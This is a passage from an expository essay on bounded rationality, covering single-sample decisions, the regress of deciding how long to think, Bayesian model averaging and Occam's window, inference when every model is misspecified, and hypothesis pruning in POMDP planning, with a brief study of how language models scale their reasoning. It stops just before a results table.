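Whether an agent counts as resource-rational depends on what counts as a limit. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, counts any psychological factor that impairs performance as a limit, so every agent is resource-rational by definition. This definition may help psychologists discover people's limits, but we can't use it to show that a doctor was right to stop looking for another diagnosis. To judge that, we need to specify her limits independently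 of her mistake.

### When one sample is enough

People often seem to decide after considering only one or a few possibilities. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue in *One and Done?* that this can be the best use of people's time.

Suppose one of two options is right, and a full calculation would give option A a probability of 70%. An agent that does the calculation always chooses A and is right 70% of the time. Another agent draws one possible state of the world at random from the correct posterior and picks whichever option is right in that state. It chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, so it is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. If it draws three samples and follows the majority, it chooses A 78.4% of the time and is right 61% of the time.

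| Method | Right when A has a 70% chance | Right on average |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50% | 50% |
| One sample | 58% | 67% |
| Majority of three samples | 61% | 70% |
| Exact calculation | 70% | 75% |

The last column assumes that the better option's probability is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. One sample does better on average here than in the 70% case, which is close to its worst. When the two options are almost equally likely, even a perfect calculation hardly beats guessing, and when one is almost certain, a single sample nearly always picks it.

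A second sample would not help, because it can only agree with the first or produce a tie. An agent that used Russell and Wefald's definition with the one-step shortcut would therefore stop after one sample even if sampling took no time or effort.

Suppose the agent makes such choices all day, taking ten seconds to carry out each choice and one second to draw each sample. In the 70% case, it would make about 180 correct choices an hour by guessing, 190 with one sample per choice and 170 with three. Exact calculation would beat one sample only if it took less than about 3.3 seconds per choice.

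These figures assume that a mistake loses the agent only time. If each mistake also lost as much as a correct choice gained, the agent would net 52 an hour with one sample and 63 with three. People seem to think harder when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues compared 25 experiments in which people repeatedly guessed which of two options would pay off, and inferred from the choices how many samples people were using. The inferred number was higher in experiments where a better strategy would have earned more money (a correlation of 0.61).

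The argument also depends on having samples from the correct posterior. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that a Markov chain search, like the one that started at stomach cancer, may need many steps to produce one. No number of samples will lead a physician who has never heard of aortic tears to consider that diagnosis.

The argument also fails when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, in which a player spins the cylinder of a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and fires it at his own head. Someone who imagined a single outcome would see an empty chamber five times out of six and might decide to play. Even if he imagined three outcomes, all three would be empty chambers 58% of the time. Vul and colleagues suggest drawing high-stakes outcomes more often, as utility-weighted sampling does.

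### What is an unknown hypothesis worth?

Calculating the value of a computation requires a probability for each possible result. The doctor could provide these probabilities when she wondered about a tear, because she already knew what a tear was. When she is deciding whether to look for an explanation she hasn't thought of, she can't tell what she might find, how probable it would seem or which action it would favour.

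She may still be able to estimate the value of the search from its track record. Horvitz suggests testing a method on whole classes of problems to learn how well it performs, which doesn't require knowing what it will produce next time. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients for whom doctors spent an extra five minutes looking for other explanations. The search changed the treatment of ten patients, with an average benefit of 40 points per change. The expected benefit is then 0.4 points per patient, so the search is worthwhile if spending the five minutes loses less than that.

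The HyGene model of memory includes a cruder version of this estimate, in which the search ends after several failures in a row. A written record is probably more reliable than a person's sense of how much is left to find. The students who worked on the parking problem, for example, badly underestimated how much they had left to find.

But a record can't include explanations that nobody found, and it may miss the rare discoveries that matter most. If one search in 10,000 detected the start of an epidemic, and each detection was worth 10,000 points, these detections would add one point to the average benefit of a search and make searching more than three times as valuable. A record of 1,000 searches would have a 90% chance of containing no such case.

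### Thinking about whether to think

Estimating the value of thinking itself takes thought. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out of the room. The robot knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but fails to work out that the bomb will come along.

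The first robot's designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of an action before acting. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The designers then build a third robot that separates the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones. The bomb explodes while this robot is still listing consequences to ignore.

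Dennett's story is about the frame problem. The name originally referred to the narrower problem, in logic, of describing an action's effects without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers often use it more broadly for the problem of deciding what is relevant to a piece of reasoning, as Icard (2014) describes it in *The Algorithmic Mind*. The third robot fails because it tries to solve this problem by reasoning about every consequence.

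Horvitz accounts for the time such decisions take by subtracting it from the time available for the original problem. But an agent could also ask how long to spend deciding how long to think, and so on without end. In 1954, Savage considered treating calculation as an act that a person must decide whether to perform, but he suspected that any formal attempt to do so would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

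In 1967 Savage gave the example of someone betting on a remote digit of π. Decision theory assumes that people know all the logical consequences of what they know, so to comply with it the person would have to work out the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize. He wondered whether anyone could add the cost of thinking to the theory without creating a paradox.

Ian Hacking replied in the same journal issue that the regress was not paradoxical. He argued that people can account for the time and effort of thinking at as many levels as they like, provided that they ignore the time and effort of the final decision about how to think. For example, a scientist might spend ten minutes deciding whether to run an exact calculation or a random simulation, but those minutes hardly matter when either one could take a computer hours.

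This is a good answer for the scientist, but Icard objects that Hacking gives no general reason to expect the final decision to take little effort. The third robot's final decision took a lot. Icard also argues that nobody can consult decision theory before every choice. A driver speeding towards a fork in the road should choose at once, so a theory that accounts for the time and effort of thinking must sometimes recommend not deliberating. But consulting the theory is a form of deliberation, so a driver who consulted it would already be going against its recommendation.

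Icard's solution is a quick check of whether to think or act, which the agent makes before it starts deliberating and after each step. The check works like a reflex, responding to a few simple cues such as how much is at stake and how much time remains. Because the check involves no deliberation, the agent does not have to decide whether to perform it. The agent can still think about how to think when it has time.

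Agents can learn these habits, or their designers can work them out in advance. Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello used past experience to estimate which computations were worth doing. According to Icard, it searched thirteen times more efficiently than the standard method. Skirzyński and colleagues used a computer to discover good planning strategies by trial and error, with a penalty for each computation. They then turned the strategies into flowcharts. In three large experiments, people who received the flowcharts planned better.

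Learned habits stop the regress because the agent no longer has to justify each decision to think or act as it makes it. Forming the habit may have taken someone a great deal of work, but that work can serve many later decisions. However, habits depend on familiar cues. A doctor who has learned to think longer about sudden, severe pain will decide too quickly when a tear causes only mild discomfort.

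### Do language models adjust their reasoning?

Language models that write out their reasoning face a similar choice about how much to think. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tests whether models change how they reason as a problem gets harder, even without training that explicitly rewards them for saving computation.

Hu and colleagues created 3,000 problems that resemble finding which two of several switches control a lamp. Each problem gives the rule, such as "the lamp is lit only if both switches are on", and lists which switches were on in each trial and whether the lamp was lit. The number of possible pairs grows from three with three switches to 120 with 16. The problems used ten different rules and were given to two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models. One model from each company had special training in reasoning.

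A language model could check one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each one ruled out. Another language model classified the written reasoning and agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 test answers. The models being tested mostly checked pairs one by one when there were very few switches, and used elimination more as the number of switches grew. In the statistical model that fitted best, doubling the number of pairs roughly doubled the odds of elimination, while each additional trial reduced those odds by about 14%. But this statistical model left most of the variation in strategy unexplained.

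The models used elimination less when the lamp was lit only if exactly one of the two switches was on (a rule called XOR), or only if both were in the same position (XNOR). Hu and colleagues think this is because each trial then rules out fewer pairs. That seems wrong if each switch is on half the time, since a trial would rule out about half of the incorrect pairs under these rules and only about three eighths under the "both on" rule. A better explanation may be that the model has to keep track of pairs under XOR and XNOR, whereas under the "both on" rule it can rule out every switch that is off whenever the lamp is lit.

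DeepSeek-R1, one of the models with special training, wrote more when there were more switches or trials, and more for XOR and XNOR than for the other rules. Its accuracy stayed nearly perfect. DeepSeek-V3, which lacked this training, became less accurate on XOR and XNOR as the number of switches grew. When it had to answer without writing out any reasoning, its accuracy quickly fell to around chance or zero.

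These results show that the length of the models' reasoning varies with the problem, but they are weaker evidence that the models weigh the benefits of thinking longer against the drawbacks. Almost any method takes longer when there is more to check, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the length may instead reflect the models' difficulty in keeping track of intermediate results. The task also had no penalty for thinking longer, so the experiment could not show whether the models would stop when further thought was no longer worthwhile.

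## Which statistical models can be discarded, and what if none is true?

Unlike the doctor, statisticians can often write down every hypothesis of a certain kind. They group these hypotheses into models. A statistical model is a family of hypotheses about how some data arose, with one or more adjustable numbers called parameters. "This coin has some fixed bias" is a model, and the bias is its parameter. There are usually too many models to use them all. In *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models*, Madigan and Raftery (1991) count about 4.2 × 10^18 patterns in which ten variables could influence one another, each a separate model.

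Many researchers try several models, pick the best one and then carry on as if it were true. This hides part of their uncertainty. Bayesian model averaging avoids the problem by weighting each model's answer by that model's posterior probability. If Δ is the quantity of interest and D the data,

P(Δ | D) = Σ P(Δ | M, D) × P(M | D)

where the sum runs over the models M. Suppose one model has a posterior of 70% and puts a patient's risk of a heart attack at 10%, while another has a posterior of 30% and puts the risk at 40%. The average is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%. A doctor who used only the more probable model would tell the patient 10%.

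Averaging tends to predict well. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) report that it improved predictions of new data in their examples. Porwal and Raftery (2022), in *Comparing methods for statistical inference with model uncertainty*, tried 21 popular methods on simulations based on real datasets, and three versions of model averaging did best across all the tasks. (Raftery is one of the people who developed the approach.)

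### How averaging penalises a complicated model

A model's posterior is proportional to its prior times its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the values its parameters could take:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ

Here θ stands for the parameters, and P(θ | M) is their prior. *Best-first Model Merging for Hidden Markov Model Induction* illustrates the idea with two election pundits. One gives candidates A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each, and the other gives A and B 1/2 each and ignores C. If B wins, someone who trusted the pundits equally beforehand should now give the second 60% and the first 40%, because the first spread the probability over more candidates.

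A model with an adjustable parameter spreads its bets in the same way. Compare the hypothesis that a coin is fair with a model in which its bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%:

| Heads in 100 tosses | Best-fitting bias, relative to a fair coin | Average over all biases, relative to a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 7.5 | 0.91 |
| 65 | 97 | 11.5 |

With 60 heads, a bias of 60% makes the data 7.5 times as probable as a fair coin does. But most other biases fit the data badly, so the flexible model, which averages over all of them, does slightly worse than the fair coin. In every row, averaging reduces the flexible model's score by a factor of about eight. Statisticians call this reduction the Occam factor, after the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations. With 65 heads, the better fit outweighs this reduction.

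In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys favoured simple models by giving them higher priors. *It's all in your head* (2026) traces the later discovery that Bayesian inference penalises flexible models even without such priors, because it averages over their parameters instead of choosing the best values. The penalty is larger when the prior covers many parameter values that fit the data poorly, so it depends on the prior as well as on the number of parameters. If the flexible model had allowed only biases between 40% and 60%, 50 heads would have favoured the fair coin by about 1.7 to 1 instead of 8 to 1.

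### Occam's window

In 1994, Madigan and Raftery proposed Occam's window, a way to average over far fewer models. They first drop every model whose posterior probability is less than 1/20 of the best model's. They then drop any model that is less probable than a simpler version of itself. For example, if "smoking and family history both affect blood pressure" has a lower posterior probability than "only smoking affects blood pressure", they drop the first model.

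They chose 20 by analogy with the 5% cut-off for statistical significance, and they mention a proposal to use 1,000 for forensic evidence in criminal cases. *Bayesian Model Averaging for Ensemble-Based Estimates of Solvation Free Energies* (2016) applies the rule through the BIC, a score that approximates the marginal likelihood, and keeps models within 6 points of the best. A gap of 6 points corresponds to a factor of e³, or about 20, so the cut-off is effectively the same.

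In one of Madigan and Raftery's examples, the data covered six risk factors for heart disease in 1,841 men. Four models remained after the others were discarded, with posterior probabilities of 52%, 40%, 5% and 4%. Only the two most probable models contained a direct link between smoking and blood pressure, so the link had a probability of about 92%.

They then analysed the same men with a related class of models, in which links have no direction. This time two models survived, and both contained the link, so the link seemed certain. But a version of the better model that differed only in lacking the link had fallen just outside the window. If they had set the cut-off slightly lower, that version would have had a posterior probability of around 4%.

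### A low cut-off can discard a lot

Dropping one improbable model makes little difference, but the rule may drop a great many. The table compares two sets of posteriors:

| | Six models | 201 models |
|---|---|---|
| Posteriors | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 | One at 0.10 and 200 at 0.0045 |
| Cut-off (best divided by 20) | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Models the rule keeps | 4 | 1 |
| Total probability it drops | 4% | 90% |
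| Models needed to keep 95% | 4 | 190 |

A threshold on the ratio between two models' probabilities therefore puts no useful limit on the total probability omitted. By the earlier bound, omissions could shift an expected value on a 100-point scale by up to 4 points with the six models and up to 90 with the 201. If the best of the 201 models puts a patient's risk at 20% and the others average 40%, the full average is 38%, but the rule would give 20%. An agent that wants to limit this error should set a threshold on the total instead, adding models from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%. This selects the same four of the six models as Occam's window, but saves almost no work with the 201.

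Madigan and Raftery knew that the models they discarded might have a large total probability. They say this is typical, because the many models with small posterior probabilities contribute substantially to the sum. But they don't regard their method as an approximation to the average over all models. Scientists abandon theories that predict much worse than their competitors, and Madigan and Raftery argue that a model discredited this way should not contribute to the answer.

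This is a good argument against any one of the 200 models, but a weak argument against all of them together. If one person holds 200 raffle tickets and 200 other people hold nine each, the first person is 22 times as likely to win as any of the others, yet will probably lose. Likewise, with 200 rivals, it would not be very surprising if one of them fitted the data better than the true model by luck.

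The result also depends on how finely someone divides the models. If the 200 were small variations on one idea, a statistician could have listed them as a single model with a posterior of 90%, and the rule would have kept it.

There is still a case for dropping them. According to the solvation study, poor models can together spoil a prediction even when each has a low weight. *Bayesian Model Averaging of Chain Event Graphs for Robust Explanatory Modelling* (2022) adds that their total weight may be large only because nobody had the time or expertise to give implausible models suitably low priors. The 90% would then reflect a careless prior more than the world. But if that is the problem, correcting the prior would be better, since the window can't distinguish an implausible model from a plausible one that shares its support with many others.

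A discarded model may also become useful later. *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window* (2014) describes a version of Occam's window for economic forecasting that can "resurrect" models it has dropped. It searches among models similar to the current ones, so it relies on starting with a good set and on the best model changing only gradually.

### When every candidate is false

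Averaging over every model on the list still assumes that one of them is true. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the process that produced the data. Every model in the considered set can be misspecified in this sense.

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 60% of the time, and thinks them equally likely. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 60% are

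(0.6/0.3)^50 × (0.4/0.7)^50 ≈ 794

or about 800 to 1. The agent is now almost certain of a false hypothesis. It would accept a bet that pays $1 on heads and loses $1.40 on tails, which it values at about 4 cents, although the bet really loses 20 cents on average.

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed what happens as data accumulate. Under certain conditions, belief concentrates on the candidate nearest to the truth, or on several if they are equally near. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts than the truth does. If g(x) is the true probability of outcome x and p(x) is the candidate's,

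KL = Σ g(x) × log[g(x)/p(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the fair coin is 0.020 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 30% hypothesis. On average, each toss adds the difference, 0.067, to the logarithm of the odds in favor of the 60% hypothesis. More tosses would therefore make the agent more confident in the 60% hypothesis, even though it is false.

The nearest candidate by this measure can be the worse one to act on. Suppose 2% of patients with a certain kind of chest pain have a tear in the aorta, and a hospital is trying to decide whether the figure is 0.5% or 6%. The divergences are 0.013 and 0.019 respectively, so after 1,000 patients, including 20 with tears, the odds will be about 400 to 1 in favour of 0.5%. In the earlier example, testing was the better choice whenever the risk exceeded 1.1%, so these patients should be tested. Doctors who believe the 6% figure would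 test them, but those who believe 0.5% will send them home.

Confidence can be even less meaningful when two hypotheses are equally wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a fair coin and two hypotheses that put the probability of heads at 20% and 80%. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 80% are 4^10, or about a million to one. A fair coin produces a result at least this uneven, in either direction, in about 37% of runs. In those runs, the agent becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis although neither is better.

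A model's posterior probability is therefore hard to interpret for someone who thinks every model on the list is false. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) suggests reading it as the probability that the model is the most useful one in the family. A posterior close to 100% then means only that the model "seems less useless than the rest".

### When the nearest model loses

Berk's result suggests that an agent will end up with the best of the models it considers, even if none is true. But Grünwald and van Ommen found a fairly ordinary problem in which this can take a very long time and may never happen.

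In the simplest version, a statistician tries to predict a quantity Y from another quantity X. For half of the data points, both are zero. For the rest, X is a random number between −1 and 1, and Y is random noise that averages zero. The models are curves with up to 50 terms, and all wrongly assume that Y is equally noisy everywhere. The best curve is the simplest, a flat line at zero, which is also the true average of Y. But with 100 data points, standard Bayesian averaging favoured complicated curves and predicted badly.

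In the main experiment, Y depended on four variables, and the list included models with up to 50 variables. Over the first 100 data points, the average squared error was about three times that of the best model. Extending the list to models with up to 100 variables slowed the recovery a lot. When the noise was the same everywhere, the extra variables did no harm.

This happens because an average of models can behave unlike any of the models in it. The complicated curves all pass close to the point where half of the data lie, but disagree elsewhere. Their average therefore gives predictions with little spread at that point and more spread elsewhere, which roughly matches the noise in the data. Bayes' rule gives the models more weight for this, even though each of them predicts the average value of Y poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes works for someone who only wants good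 probabilities for the next observation, but not for someone who wants to know how Y depends on X.

They propose to repair it with a learning rate η, which weakens the effect of the data:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the agent learns nothing. If a clerk enters every coin toss twice by mistake, an agent that treats the entries as separate tosses will be too confident, and setting η to 1/2 corrects the error exactly. In practice nobody knows the right value, so the SafeBayes method tries several. For each value, it goes through the data in order and measures how well hypotheses drawn from the posterior so far would have predicted the next point. It then uses the value that predicted best, which was about 0.4 for the curves.

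SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the models were wrong, and almost as well when they included the truth. The second result matters because an agent rarely knows which situation it is in. But Grünwald and van Ommen describe their main experiment as "evilly chosen" and write that nobody yet knows how often real data cause the same trouble. The 2017 journal version gives a more precise account of the cause.

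Lowering the learning rate does not add the missing hypothesis. In the example with candidates of 30% and 60%, a rate of 0.4 reduces the odds from 800 to 1 to about 14 to 1, but they return to 800 to 1 after 250 tosses. Adding every bias between the candidates would solve the problem for a coin. For the curves, Grünwald and van Ommen say the equivalent would be allowing arbitrary mixtures of noise, which is impractical.

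Jewson describes a wider family of repairs, which start from a different justification of Bayes' rule. The posterior is also the distribution q over the parameters that minimises

E[−log P(D | θ)] + KL(q, prior)

where E is an average over q. The first term is small when the parameters fit the data, and the second is small when beliefs stay close to the prior. This gives an agent a reason to use the posterior without assuming that any model is true. It also lets the agent replace the first term with another measure of fit.

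Using a measure of fit other than the logarithm can be useful because the logarithmic penalty for a surprise has no upper limit. The second pundit gave candidate C no chance, so a single win for C would permanently reduce that pundit's probability to zero, even if a clerk had recorded the win by mistake and every other forecast had been excellent. Other measures limit the effect of any one observation. Jewson calls the field new and fast-moving, and cites work from 2025 that derives a learning rate from assumptions about only the mean and variance of the data. No single learning rate can correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once, and each measure of fit leads to a different "nearest" hypothesis when the model is wrong, so the agent still has to decide which kind of error matters most.

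### Checking the list and combining its members

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that statisticians should look for evidence that their models are wrong. In a predictive check, a statistician simulates data from the fitted model and compares it with the real data. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the probability of 50 or fewer heads in 100 tosses is only 2.7%, and the probability of 500 or fewer in 1,000 tosses is about one in ten billion. The agent with odds of 800 to 1 in favour of 60% could therefore have noticed that something was wrong, even though its odds did not indicate this.

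A check can reveal a misfit, but someone still has to come up with a better model. Gelman and Shalizi think good Bayesian statistics works this way in practice, with the new model coming from outside the calculation. A check also detects only the kinds of misfit it tests for. A coin that alternated perfectly between heads and tails would pass a test of how many heads it produced but fail a test of how often the result changed from one toss to the next.

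Another remedy, called stacking, uses the existing models without supposing that one of them is true. Yuling Yao and colleagues recommended it for this situation in 2018. It chooses the weights that make the combined forecast best at predicting data points left out of the fitting. In the coin example, it gives a weight of 1/3 to the 30% hypothesis and 2/3 to the 60% hypothesis, because 1/3 × 30% + 2/3 × 60% = 50%. This table shows how the methods value the bet that really loses 20 cents:

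| Method, after 50 heads in 100 tosses | Probability of heads | Apparent value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Model averaging | 60.0% | +4 cents |
| Averaging with a learning rate of 0.4 | 58.1% | −1 cent |
| Averaging after adding a fair coin to the list | 51.1% | −17 cents |
| Stacking | 50.0% | −20 cents |

Stacking does best here because the truth lies between the two candidates. If the candidates had been 60% and 80%, stacking would have put all the weight on 60%, and the agent would have taken the bet. Stacking's weights are also not probabilities that a model is true. An agent that treated them that way would think there was a two in three chance that the coin always favoured heads, so it would give ten heads in a row a probability of 0.4%, which is four times too high.

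Model averaging normally identifies the true model if it is on the list. If it isn't, averaging can put nearly all the weight on one model even when a mixture would predict better. Stacking is therefore safer when an agent doubts its list and its decision depends on the next outcome. An agent that needs to know which explanation is right, for example to choose a treatment, has more reason to search for new hypotheses after a failed check.

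### An agent that keeps two models

All these methods require the agent to work with the whole list of models. *The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 1992) studies an agent that can handle only two at a time. In each period, the agent forecasts with its current model and picks an alternative at random. It then multiplies each model's prior by the probability that model gave to all the data so far, and keeps the model with the larger product. Like the sampling methods that may describe human thought, this procedure never requires the sum over all models in Bayes' rule.

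Laskey proves that an agent's forecasts will converge to the correct ones if the set of possible models is finite and contains the truth, and the agent returns to each model infinitely often. With equal priors, an agent that started with the 60% hypothesis would drop it once it considered a fair coin as the alternative, since 50 heads in 100 tosses favours a fair coin by 7.7 to 1. If the agent had initially thought a fair coin ten times less likely, it would need more tosses. The search can concentrate on models similar to the current one. Laskey notes that an agent searching this way would spend long periods making small corrections and occasionally switch to a very different theory, much as Thomas Kuhn described the history of science.

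To make these comparisons, the agent has to remember all the past data. Laskey therefore also considers an agent that compares two models using only the data from a trial period. This agent never settles permanently on one model, because the data from a trial can always favour the wrong model by chance. If the coin is fair and the agent is comparing that model with the 60% hypothesis, it will wrongly switch to 60% after 38% of trials of ten tosses, 14% of trials of 100 and 0.07% of trials of 1,000. Longer trials make these mistakes rarer, but they also leave the agent using a bad model for longer, so Laskey suggests starting with short trials and gradually lengthening them.

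When no model is true, the agent with a full memory settles on the one with the best average logarithmic score, which is again the nearest candidate. So Laskey's method saves computation but doesn't solve misspecification. It helps with hypotheses that the agent could generate but hasn't yet compared. The proof also gives little information about how soon the agent will find a good model. For Laskey, that depends on how the agent chooses alternatives, and Laskey suggests that it look for clues in the current model's failures.

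### Ranking theories when the truth may be missing

An agent that hasn't considered the true theory may still want to know which of its theories has the most support. In *Novel Predictions for Boundedly Rational Agents*, Fuchs and Hartmann (2024) compare such an agent with an ideal one that knows every possible theory. Both set their priors by a rule called maximum entropy, which makes probabilities as even as the known constraints allow. Fuchs and Hartmann prove that the bounded agent gives its theories the same relative probabilities as the ideal agent if the bounded agent knows everything those theories predict.

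Without that condition, the ranking can be wrong. In their example, two theories make predictions about two quantities, and the second predicts one of them with certainty. The maximum entropy rule gives lower priors to theories that make more specific predictions, so the ideal agent gives the first theory a prior of 62%. An agent that has overlooked the second quantity doesn't know how specific the second theory is, and gives the first a prior of only 40%.

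This reversal comes from the rule for setting priors. An agent that already had priors for the two theories would not need to change them because it had overlooked a prediction. It would go wrong only when relevant evidence arrived. So the example supports working out what one's theories imply more than it supports the claim that overlooking a prediction always distorts how the theories are ranked.

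The proof also bears on an old dispute about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from explaining one that scientists already knew. Fuchs and Hartmann conclude that the support is the same if everything else is equal. Einstein's general relativity can therefore gain as much support from explaining a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had found decades earlier, as it would have gained from predicting it.

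People can design a theory to fit data they have already seen. After seeing 100 tosses, someone could propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence. This hypothesis makes the data 2^100 times as probable as a fair coin does, but there were 2^100 such hypotheses to choose from, and no reason before the tosses to prefer this one. If its prior is no higher than an equal share among them, its advantage disappears. An agent that adds a hypothesis after a failed check has to judge what prior the hypothesis deserved before the data came in, and can easily set it too high because the hypothesis fits so well.

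## Can a planning agent discard hypotheses with a guarantee?

A planning agent has to allow for evidence it has not yet seen, because what it does now affects what it will find out later. Suppose a robot is driving towards a goal when its sensor picks up part of a wall. Its map shows two similar walls, one along a corridor that leads to the goal and the other beside a pit. Barenboim and colleagues use this example to show the danger of settling on one hypothesis too early. With some invented values, and a probability of 80% for the corridor, the choice looks like this:

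| Action | Value if it is the corridor | Value if it is the pit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Look around first | 95 | 70 | 90 |

The robot should look around first. An agent with only one hypothesis left sees no value in gathering information. If the robot had dropped the pit from the hypotheses it considered, it would have valued driving on at 100 and looking around at 95, so it would have driven on.

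Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of sets of possible states, actions and observations, with a reward at each step. It also specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and how likely each observation is in each state. The agent never sees the state directly. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule. A policy is a rule for what to do after any history of actions and observations, and the aim is to find one with the highest expected total reward. In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) give the example of parents deciding when to feed a baby, whose hunger they have to guess from its mood and the time since its last feed.

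### Why the hypotheses multiply

As with combinations of diseases, the number of hypotheses doubles each time the robot glimpses a wall that could be either of the two. Ten glimpses give 1,024 hypotheses, and thirty give more than a billion. *Resolving Multiple-Dynamic Model Uncertainty in Hypothesis-Driven Belief-MDPs* (2024) describes a second source of branching, uncertainty about how things move. If there were also three possible patterns of movement at each step, ten steps would give about 60 million hypotheses.

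Finding the best policy is therefore very hard in general. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that it is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-hard problems described earlier, and probably harder. Approximating the best policy is also hard in the worst case.

Dobson and colleagues prove that planning is easier when some method of guessing the state from a single observation is right with at least a fixed probability, whatever the state is. For example, if every view could come from only two places, a coin toss between them would be right half the time. After seven such guesses, there is a 99% chance that at least one was right. The agent doesn't know which one, but it can keep track of how long ago the last correct guess probably was, which takes much less memory than storing the whole history. The time needed to find a nearly optimal plan then grows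 faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than exponentially.

### How planners prune, and how the truth gets lost

Most planners shorten the list instead. Some keep only the K most probable hypotheses, and others drop every hypothesis below some threshold. A third group, including the widely used POMCP and DESPOT, represents the belief by a limited number of particles, each a possible state. These planners simulate many futures, each starting from one particle, and compare how well the actions turn out. Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, explain that POMCP's guarantee holds only as computation grows without limit, while a version of DESPOT has one that holds with high probability after a finite time.

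A small sample can miss the true state, just as ten random draws would usually miss the tear in the aorta. Particle filters copy the more likely particles, but this can't bring back a state that is no longer in the sample. Even if later observations fit the missing state perfectly, the planner will compare them only with the states it still has.

Simulated futures can also make a planner too confident. When observations are continuous, like distance readings, two simulations almost never produce the same reading. The planner then links each simulated reading only to the hypothesis that produced it, so it acts as if its next reading will reveal which wall it saw. Barenboim and colleagues avoid this by weighing every retained hypothesis against each simulated reading.

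Lemberg and Indelman (2025), in *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models*, argue against pruning more generally. They point out that a planner can't be sure which hypotheses are most probable until it has calculated the probabilities of all of them, which is the work pruning is supposed to save. Rescaling also makes the agent overconfident, and the agent can't notice if new evidence favours a discarded hypothesis, because it no longer calculates that hypothesis's probability.

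Their alternative is to keep every hypothesis and find a faster way to add them up. Suppose a robot has to identify ten objects, each of one of five types, which gives 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations. In their model, once the positions of the objects and the robot are given, the type of one object provides no information about the type of another. The sum over all the combinations therefore equals a product of ten five-term sums, so the robot needs only 50 terms for each set of positions. In simulations, this was about as accurate as going through every combination. The robot still has to sample the positions. It can also include every combination in its estimate of a plan's value only if it commits to a fixed sequence of actions and has a suitable goal, such as staying out of unsafe areas.

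A planner can also replace hypotheses when the old ones fail. The planner in *Tru-POMDP* (2025) queries a language model for new hypotheses if observations have eliminated most of the probability in its sample. With a threshold of 30%, a sample that retained only 20% would trigger a query, and the new hypotheses would share the other 80%. This helps when no hypothesis in the sample fits the observations, but not when a false one fits well enough to keep its probability, as the wrong wall might.

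### A limit on what pruning can lose

Barenboim and colleagues accept that the planner will prune, and calculate how much it could lose. At each step of a simulated future, their planner discards some hypotheses and rescales the rest to form a pruned belief. Let δ_τ be the probability it discards at step τ, measured among the hypotheses that had survived until then. They prove that for a plan of T steps with rewards of at most Rmax, pruning changes the value of any policy by at most

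Rmax × [T × δ₀ + Σₖ Σ_τ E(δ_τ)]

where k runs from 1 to T, τ runs from 1 to k, and E is an average over the observations the agent might receive. This extends the bound for a single decision to a series of decisions. The planner can calculate it from the survivors alone, without working out what would have become of the hypotheses it discarded.

The double sum is there because a hypothesis discarded at one step is also missing from all the later ones. With ten steps and a maximum reward of 1, the bound depends on the timing as follows:

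| When the planner discards 1% | Maximum error in the policy's value |
|---|---|
| Only at the start | 0.10 |
| Only at step 5 | 0.06 |
| Only at step 10 | 0.01 |
| At the start and at every step | 0.65 |

Ten rewards can add up to at most 10, so even the largest of these errors is 6.5% of the maximum. But pruning can make one policy look better than it is and another look worse, so a planner that picks the policy that looks best could lose up to twice the bound, or 1.3.

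The planner can also use the bound in reverse. The user chooses an acceptable error ε, and the planner works out how much probability it may discard at each step:

Δ = 2ε / [Rmax × (T² + 3T)]

For an error of 0.65, this gives 1% per step over ten steps, but only 0.28% over twenty. The planner then discards hypotheses until their total probability is as close to Δ as possible without exceeding it. The number it keeps depends on the belief rather than being fixed in advance. With a limit of 1%, the planner can drop all the other hypotheses if one has a probability of 99.5%, but it can drop only ten if 1,024 are equally probable.

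Barenboim and colleagues tested this rule with a simulated robot that had to visit three waypoints in order, with ambiguous landmarks near each one. Every method had 20 seconds for planning, and the table gives the results of ten trials with the best setting for each:

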